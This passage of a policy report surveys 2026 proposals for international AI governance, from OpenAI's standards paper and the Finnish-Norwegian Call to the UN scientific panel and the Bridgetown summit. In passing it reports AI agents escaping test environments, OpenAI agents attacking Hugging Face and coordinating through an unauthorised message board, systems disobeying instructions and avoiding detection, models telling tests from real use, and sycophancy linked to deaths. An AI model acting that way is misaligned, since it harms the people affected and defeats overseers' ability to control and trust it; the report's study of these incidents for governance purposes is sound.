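The third is probably the easiest to agree on and the most useful in the near term. If one government counts every escape from a test environment and another counts only cases with real damage, nobody can tell whether the problem is growing. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI official says the rules should cover incidents in testing as well as after release, so they would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI also wants secure channels for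 governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new threats.

OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses" and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. In 2023 it had wanted an authority that could inspect projects and restrict deployment. Its international proposal has therefore weakened, even though the evidence of danger has grown. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was writing for the Trump administration, which was never going to accept an international licensing authority. Much of its case is about American influence. It argues that if the United States doesn't shape the global framework now, a fragmented one will form around it.

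Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI went further on 9 September, calling for mandatory safety requirements in the United States. Combining international standards with national law makes sense, and OpenAI compares it to aviation, where countries share technical standards and each enforces them through its own law. But a government that passes no such law could still ignore the standards. China's place is also less clear than it was in May, because none of the ten institutes is Chinese and an American agency would coordinate the work.

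### The Finnish and Norwegian Call

On the day OpenAI published its standards paper, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

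The signatories also want to do all this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This clause limits safety rules by giving poorer countries grounds to object to rules that would shut them out. The signatories offer these countries access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help a regulator check whether a chatbot is safe in Kiswahili. This is help with safety, however, and the Call contains no promise of models, compute or money.

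The power to convene states is its most original element. If evaluators found that a new model could help a novice plan a biological attack, the institution could call an urgent meeting of governments to decide on a joint response, without needing authority over the developer. A capability threshold also avoids a weakness of compute limits, which become less effective every year as algorithms improve. But it relies on tests, which models can increasingly distinguish from ordinary use, and on companies giving testers access. Someone would also have to define the thresholds, a task that governments had left unfinished since the Seoul summit.

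Governments would still have to negotiate all the details, as Hindustan Times (2026) points out. Guterres welcomed the Call.

Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch on 21 September. They represented 20 countries, including two signatories from Finland, and the European Commission. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain signed, but no Latin American or low-income country did. The United States, China, Britain and France were also missing at the launch. Without the United States and China, the signatories can build an institution but cannot give it access to the most important companies it would need to examine. By November the Call reportedly had the support of 32 states and the Commission.

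### Certifying states instead of companies

The third design comes from an older paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or individual AI projects. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. The proposed organization is modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

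Aviation is the clearest example of how this works. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, audits states but cannot ground an airline, so other states impose the penalties. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart no longer met international standards. Mexican airlines could then keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, however good their safety records were. Mexico strengthened its law and its regulator, and the American regulator lifted the restriction in September 2023.

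In shipping, the country where a ship is registered has to enforce the international rules, and inspectors in foreign ports can detain a ship that breaks them. The Financial Action Task Force reviews each country's laws against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps. Foreign banks then check money from these countries more closely, which makes business slower and more expensive.

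An AI version would run roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards, for example that every developer of a frontier model must test it for dangerous abilities.
2. The organization reviews whether a state has put the standards into law and has a regulator able to enforce them.
3. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that contain or rely on AI from uncertified ones.
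5. They may also refuse to sell uncertified states advanced chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggest that applying both kinds of restriction could itself be a condition of certification.

This avoids two problems of an IAEA for AI. National regulators examine the companies, so no foreign inspector needs to see a developer's model weights. The penalty also does not depend on the Security Council, because each member controls its own trade and nobody can veto its decisions.

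The drawback is that the organization learns much less, because it certifies regulators rather than individual models. Even a well-regarded regulator can miss a dangerous product. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A national regulator could also be lenient with its country's leading AI company, particularly if the government sees that company as a strategic asset.

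The penalty is also weakest against the most powerful countries. In 2016 reviewers for the Financial Action Task Force found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force never put the country on its grey list. If the United States refused to seek an AI certificate, other countries would have to ban most of the AI they use, and few would.

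Certification could easily become another barrier for poorer countries. The grey list consists mostly of developing countries, and South Africa needed more than two and a half years to get off it. A country with no frontier developer poses little danger at the frontier, yet a call-centre company there that uses AI might lose foreign customers because its government has no AI regulator. Lighter requirements for such countries, or money and training to help them meet the full ones, would solve much of this problem.

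### The three designs compared

| | OpenAI's US-led forum | Finnish and Norwegian Call | State certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States in the lead, with ten countries' safety institutes; China possible in May | Potentially all UN members | Any state that passes the review |
| Powers | Technical standards that governments may adopt | Still to be negotiated: standards and calling states together | Granting or refusing a certificate, with trade restrictions by members |
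| Verification | Shared measurements and incident reports | Independent evaluators, and an institution that "enables" verification | Audits of each state's laws and regulator |
| What a joining state gains | In July, access to the technology; in September, shared standards and warnings | Evaluation expertise and a seat when a model crosses a threshold | Trade in AI products and, possibly, access to chips |

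The designs could be combined. The network of institutes in OpenAI's paper could write the standards that a certifying organization needs, and the institution in the Call could do the certifying. The harder choice is between a body that the United States leads and one that belongs to all UN members, because many governments would object to the first and the American government had already rejected the second.

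### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September and called a meeting on AI and international security. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and supported an international framework. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the members.

Altman argued that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them, according to Arab News. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. In line with OpenAI's paper, he called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warnings.

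Amodei went somewhat further, telling the Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole if people managed it badly, and singling out biological weapons and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify what others were doing. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also called for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents.

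A ban on AI-made biological weapons would add less than it appears to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing such weapons by any means. The Convention has no inspectors, however. The ban would be more useful if it also required governments to make developers block dangerous requests, and more useful still if somebody checked that the blocks worked.

Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". He said some leading companies' systems had acted against their instructions and tried to avoid detection. He named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. Like Altman and Amodei, he wanted shared incident reporting, beginning with a common definition of an incident. He also asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, which would require developers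 to change how they build models, not just how they test them.

The United States and China took opposite sides on global governance. Either can veto a Council decision, so their disagreement mattered more than British and French support for the briefers.

### The American case for national rules

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, a word the Trump administration uses for AI in general. Voters cannot remove an international regulator, and his argument was partly about accountability. He said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (A News, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026).

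Kratsios also denied that an international AI body was needed. The United States leads at the frontier and, in his view, has already acted to keep development safe, so he saw rapid progress as no reason to pause development or add global structures. International talks could cover best practices, while each country built its own expertise and infrastructure. He thought the world would benefit from AI only through an open system of cooperation based on this national capacity.

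The rest of the case concerns growth and rivalry with China. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he would not stifle it. The administration fears that any pause would give China a chance to catch up in a technology that Washington considers central to national and economic security. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that some American supporters of faster development think losing this race would threaten US superpower status.

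The accountability argument is the best of these. A UN agency might well be slow, and governments that restrict speech could try to use it against content they dislike. But national rules do not solve the problem that Bengio described. Kenya can regulate how Kenyan banks use an American model, but not how a company in San Francisco trains or tests it. An escaped agent might still attack Kenyan computers. Certification would answer part of Kratsios's objection, because national legislatures would still write and enforce the laws.

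Rivalry with China is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a limit that also binds China, if the United States could verify China's compliance. With present methods, it could verify only the largest training runs with much confidence, so an American government has some reason to be cautious even about a joint limit.

The administration relies on voluntary action at home and direct talks with China instead of a global regulator. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary code, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the code a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. A voluntary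 code fits Kratsios's argument rather badly, since he had told the Council that elected representatives would legislate, and OpenAI was still asking for mandatory national requirements two weeks before he spoke.

The talks with China are more promising. The weekend before the Council met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an AI dialogue in which each country would notify the other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) also mentions a possible hotline. Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

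Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, and Beijing took it for a deliberate strike. It needs no inspectors and two governments can set it up quickly, but it informs only those two. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify any country that their nuclear accidents might affect, directly or through the IAEA. Nothing similar exists for AI, so countries such as Norway or Kenya would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on the warning.

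### China's case for global governance

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked for a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with technical standards, better laws and emergency measures. He wanted governments to give development and safety equal weight. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

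He also accused "certain major Powers", clearly meaning the United States, of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He argued that pressing other countries to choose American technology over Chinese would hold back smaller nations and split the world into incompatible technical standards, which would itself endanger security. He called for open-source AI and research cooperation, among other things, and invited countries to join China's own governance initiative.

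This position appeals to many developing countries. It also suits China, because open-source AI is often Chinese and a consensus requirement would let China block any rule it disliked. Fu wanted companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, but he did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. State media's hostile reaction to Amodei's proposal suggests that the Chinese government would be hard to persuade to accept a slowdown.

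China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian Call at its launch, although the Call is closer to China's stated position than to the American one. China may have objected to the demand for independent evaluators with real access to the models, or it may have wanted countries to join its own initiative. Either way, neither of the two leading AI powers was ready to put its companies under a body it did not control.

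### The Paris Call of 9 November

President Macron held a smaller meeting seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. They included leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Bessent attended for the United States, and seven companies sent executives, among them Altman, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The EU had no official representative on the list of participants, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes, although it has the most developed AI law of any region represented.

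The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color describes its three commitments in some detail.

Governments, developers and researchers will develop a common framework for evaluation and risk, building on the work of the international network of safety institutes. Evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

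Developers of advanced models commit to disclosing known capabilities, limits and risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and having a way to shut the models down. Policymakers commit to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

**Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories will strengthen reporting of serious incidents, including possible loss of control, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

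The repository is a good idea because each company now chooses which tests to report and how, so outsiders can rarely compare two models. A ministry without its own safety institute could also use the results for free. Liability across borders is new as well. If an AI agent from one country damages a hospital's computers in another, the hospital currently has little idea whom it could sue or where.

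Six states signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All are high-income, and all except France had signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-governmental organisations signed too, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part and stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

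The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Five of the ten companies that signed had already signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, which had missed the deadline for its framework. Most of the other five do not train frontier general-purpose models, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the signatories whose conduct matters most.

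Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards had not worked before. What happened after the Seoul summit mostly supports him, although companies there did more about the promise that had a deadline. The Paris signatories could have set a date for the repository without any new law.

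Britain took part in the meeting but was not among the first signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

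## The United Nations programme and the Bridgetown summit

While governments argued about the proposed agency, the United Nations set up three smaller initiatives: a scientific panel, an annual meeting on AI governance and a network of training centres. None can inspect a company or give it orders, but poorer countries take part by right, without an invitation from a summit host. By November 2026 the UN was trying to use them for safety as well as development.

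### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and its terms of reference included the possible functions, form and timing of a new agency. The 39 members, who served as individuals, included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, two Chinese academics and a Kenyan government envoy. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024.

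The members' main complaint was about who took part in decisions. They checked which countries had joined seven international efforts outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The G7 countries had joined all seven. The 118 countries that had joined none included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

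The members made seven recommendations, and the UN has acted on most of them in some form:

| Recommendation | Purpose | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | At work, first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings twice a year to compare rules and share incidents | One meeting held, one more due in May 2027 |
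| Standards exchange | Register of definitions and of ways to measure AI systems | Public database run by ITU and partner bodies |
| Capacity development network | Training, compute and data from linked centres | 27 centres |
| Global fund | Money for compute, data sets and testing tools | Still a proposal |
| Data framework | Common principles for the data that trains AI | UN working group on data governance |
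| AI office | Small staff to support the other six | Part of a wider UN office for digital technologies |

### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The Advisory Body said that nobody in its consultations had yet made a convincing case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Its members therefore concentrated on what the UN could achieve within about a year.

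The members also doubted the nuclear comparison, partly for the same reasons as Afina and Lewis. They added that the IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected weaponised AI to be neither. That expectation is reasonable for the misuse of an existing model, but much less so for a large training run. They were more interested in aviation and efforts against money laundering, both of which Trager and colleagues also used as models for state certification.

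They left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They named three developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain; systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state; and signs of superintelligence. The agency could then set safety standards, monitor the most dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses.

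The first of these conditions looks close to being met after the Hugging Face breach, and the UN's own scientists say that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems do not exist. But the members assigned nobody to decide when a threshold had been reached and left that to governments, even though they warned that waiting for the threat to appear might make a response too late. The technical argument for waiting has become much weaker since 2024, but the political argument has not, because the American government is now more hostile to a UN agency.

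### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI in 2024. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It calls on governments to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on international cooperation in capacity building. It calls on richer countries to help poorer ones with skills and infrastructure. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that fits Chinese complaints about American export controls on chips.

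The American resolution covers development as well as safety. Its title refers to sustainable development, and the text includes a call for help in closing digital divides. It contains nothing specific about loss of control, so "safe" has a much broader meaning in it than at Bletchley. Both resolutions passed without a vote, and the United States and China supported each other's text. Neither created a new body or a budget.

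In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and they asked Guterres for options for funding AI capacity building through voluntary contributions. He later called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*. The Compact is not legally binding, but it gave the UN a mandate that the summit series never had, and the two new bodies did not depend on what the next summit host wanted.

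### How the scientific panel works

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research in a yearly report and write shorter briefs in between. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly then voted on the whole list.

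The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which overlaps with the panel's work on frontier risk. The panel has a wider remit that includes jobs, human rights, children and development. Every UN member could vote on who would sit on the panel.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, which is very fast for the UN. They concluded that there was no scientific way to guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of agents disobeying was accumulating. They also linked sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whatever the facts, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths (dpa-AFX, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). A brief in September described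 how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Some of the most useful findings concern dangers from AI models that are far from the frontier. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, cites the case of Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and patients have been told that they received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. A clinic using such a tool could harm patients even though the underlying model is nowhere near dangerous by the standards of the Bletchley summit.

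The panel makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its work. A government can therefore accept every finding without acting on any of them. The panel also cannot make companies hand over data, so it knows only what developers and government testers choose to share about unreleased models.

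Critics doubt that the panel can stay out of politics. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already a political choice. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a trade-off. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments will only use assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain suggested that they agree on how to use evidence and handle disagreements, and publish the rules. This would let readers see whose judgement lay behind a finding, though it would not settle McNeil's objection.

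### The American vote against the panel

In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's membership, although appointments to expert panels are rarely contested. The Assembly approved the 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

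The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic competition (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

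This is hard to defend as a description of the panel, since summarising research regulates nobody, but it is more reasonable as a prediction. Oweke says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that governments could review both bodies in 2027 or 2028 and might then give them "more teeth" to work on norms. A government that wants no global rules therefore has a reason to object early. But the United States gave up some influence by objecting, because the panel went ahead without American support and other governments will use its reports.

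The opposition is more to the UN's role than to cooperation in general. At a Washington summit on supply chains in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that favoured growth. China voted for the panel and asked its members to treat capacity building as a core issue.

### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting, with no inspectors and no power to make rules. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It covered only civilian AI and had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight.

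Guterres said at the opening that all 193 nations were taking part. Stokel-Walker counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, which is still much broader participation than at any of the summits. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI (Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*).

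That number cannot be literally true, because all UN members could take part in negotiating the 2024 resolutions and the Compact, and about 118 countries had been in New Delhi five months earlier. Guterres may have been using a list similar to the Advisory Body's, since his number is close to its count of 118, which left out UN agreements and stopped in 2024. His underlying point is still right, because most of these countries had never taken part in the smaller meetings where governments discussed frontier models.

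During the preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions help to explain why the Paris and New Delhi summits moved towards access, although they are not a representative survey. Many governments run schools and clinics but have no frontier company to regulate, so they probably see a lack of skills and compute as the more immediate problem.

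In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can use, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human. The pledge is narrower than the baselines and much easier to check, because a regulator could quickly test whether a chatbot offers a suicidal teenager a helpline.

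The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. People who discussed the meeting at a Brookings forum later that month were fairly positive about developing countries' part in it, but some found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's members serve until 2029.

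Oweke did not expect the UN bodies to make a material difference in the short run. He also blamed the companies, which had called for governments to work together on safety but had not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions of it. Nighat Dad, who sat on the Advisory Body, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes were in the hands of a few companies and the governments that host them. If she is right, the Dialogue can at most put pressure on those companies and governments over frontier models, and they are not obliged to listen.

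### The network of 27 centres

The capacity-building network grew out of the Advisory Body's fourth recommendation. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started it at the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue opened. By November, the network had 27 centres in five regions.

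The members plan to run training programmes, share knowledge and promote open computing infrastructure. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped coordinate the launch. Over the previous year, it had trained officials and researchers from developing countries in AI ethics, security governance and international cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The network's centres could therefore choose to teach safety as well.

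Most of the network's work will depend on what each centre contributes. Governments nominated their own centres, so the rise to 27 shows that more have joined but is little evidence of new training or compute. A matching service is still useful. For example, a ministry in Malawi that wants to train ten auditors could look for a course in Nairobi or Shanghai without negotiating with each university separately. The network cannot supply thousands of chips, so the UN also wants a fund.

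### What $3 billion would buy

The Advisory Body proposed a Global Fund for AI to put "a floor under the AI divide". It did not promise access to frontier-scale compute, which even rich countries struggle to get. It had three main uses in mind:

- shared compute for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language
- a place where developers can adapt open models with local data, paying a modest fee for their time on the machines
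- high-quality data sets on subjects that no company has a commercial reason to cover

The members also suggested including safety and security testing tools, so that small users would not each have to check a model from scratch.

Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion in New Delhi in February 2026, in a speech that the UN published as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. The money would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The target is more than 20 times the current annual target for the IAEA's technical cooperation fund. Guterres said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and $3 billion is about 0.6% of that.

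Divided equally among the 134 countries in the developing-country bloc, the fund's $3 billion would give each about $22 million. If a country spent half of that on chips, at $50,000 each including server and networking, it could buy about 220. That is enough to adapt an open model but under 1% of the 30,000 needed to train a frontier-scale model in about three months. If all 134 countries pooled the money they had set aside for chips, they could buy 30,000, though they would still have to pay for power, buildings and staff. Pooling would therefore make a large difference, and participants at Bridgetown discussed computing capacity that countries in a region could share, though this is also only a proposal so far.

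The declaration by the hosts of the Bridgetown summit seeks initial pledges of about $3 billion but names nobody who has made one, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The United States is unlikely to pay for the kind of UN programme it has called overreach. China supports capacity building at the UN but has its own organisation to fund. The most natural donors are probably the European governments, the Gulf states and the companies that would gain customers.

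McNeil argues that the UN's drive to spread AI relies on private investment and could deepen poorer countries' dependence on the companies that already dominate the field. A fund that bought cloud computing from Amazon or Microsoft would send much of its money back to them. The risk is real, but it depends on how the fund spends. The scientific panel's brief on capacity building, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, stresses that a country does not need to build frontier models to benefit from AI, and that tools for specific tasks have already helped in health and agriculture. With open models, local data and trained staff, a country would still depend on foreign chips, but less on any one foreign supplier.

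### Why the UN went to Barbados

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the year's incidents were the reason for it. He said in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

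Gill wanted a broader idea of AI safety than the one at Bletchley. He accepted that frontier models were dangerous, but said risks arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of the local setting. Barbados, a small island state, was a sensible place to make that argument because a failure in a frontier model could disrupt its banks, hospitals or hurricane forecasts, even though it builds no such models.

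The organisers put both aims on a one-day agenda. One roundtable dealt with managing risk, including evaluations, incidents and preparedness, and the other with access, inclusion and languages. Military AI was not on the agenda. Ministers from Finland and Norway, who had launched their own Call for controls on frontier AI in September, were due to attend, along with company executives and heads of AI safety institutes. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

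### The proposed risk management framework

Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Noroeste lists six elements:

1. shared safety measures
2. common approaches to testing
3. clear safeguards and standards
4. basic transparency requirements
5. independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
6. support so that every country can put the rest into practice

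Under the framework, countries would keep their own rules but use the same terms and comparable tests, and they would share information about serious incidents and near misses. Gill described it as neither a treaty nor a regulation. For example, if Barbados wanted a chatbot for its clinics and Singapore had already tested the same model using comparable methods, Barbados could rely on Singapore's results for general safety and spend its own money on testing how the model handles Bajan, the local creole. Without common methods, Barbados would have to repeat all the tests or, more likely, would do none.

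The sixth element, a fund, separates Guterres's proposal from most of those made in the previous three years. Finland, Norway and their co-signatories offered poorer countries expertise rather than money. A country could receive money from the fund without adopting Guterres's framework, and the proposal does not oblige a rich country that adopts the framework to pay into the fund.

The fifth element is the weakest part of the design, because a framework without legal force would leave evaluators dependent on the companies' permission, as the Bletchley testing agreement did. Guterres wanted "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*), but it is still undecided who would provide it. The existing safety institutes, a new body or private auditors could do so, and the framework's strength would depend heavily on the choice.

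### Testing models in local languages

The scientific panel released its capacity-building brief just before the summit. The brief again discusses the weaker performance and safeguards of models in languages with little digital text, and describes building tests with native speakers as a practical way to measure the problem.

For such a test, speakers of the language write everyday questions with known answers, for instance about the dose of a common medicine, and harmful requests that the model should refuse. They then grade the model's replies and compare its scores with those in English. A translated English test is a poor substitute because it may miss local slang or the way people describe an illness.

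This testing is the clearest example at Bridgetown of one activity that serves both aims. A health ministry can use the same few thousand prompts to check whether a tool is useful and whether it is safe. The testing is also affordable, because it needs speakers and some computer time but no large data centre. Panel member Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, said that over 1,000 of the languages that models handle badly already had the foundations needed to close the gap. Testing does not close the gap, however, because finding errors does not correct them. A government that finds dangerous errors in Tigrinya can stop its own clinics from using the model, but to correct the errors it needs the developer, or an open model and some engineers.

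### Five hundred response teams against six

Gill also pointed to the gap between countries in their ability to respond to incidents. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have only six. These teams work out how an attacker got into a computer system, cut off the affected machines and warn other possible targets.

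The larger number of high-income countries explains little of the difference. The roughly 85 high-income economies average about six teams each, while the roughly 25 low-income ones average about one team for every four countries. The count doesn't measure the teams' size or skill, and rich countries also have more systems to protect. Even so, most low-income countries must have no such team.

This is a problem for every incident-reporting plan of 2026, including OpenAI's and the Paris Call, because somebody has to notice an incident before a government can report it. If an AI agent broke into a ministry's payment system in a country without a response team, officials might mistake it for an ordinary fault, and other countries would get no warning. Paying for a response team there would therefore also protect richer countries, which makes it one of the easier parts of the programme to justify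 to a European finance ministry.

### Mottley's demands: liability and an off switch

Prime Minister Mia Mottley was more specific than most other speakers. An interviewer asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an off switch to cut access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the power to cut access should be a condition of sale.

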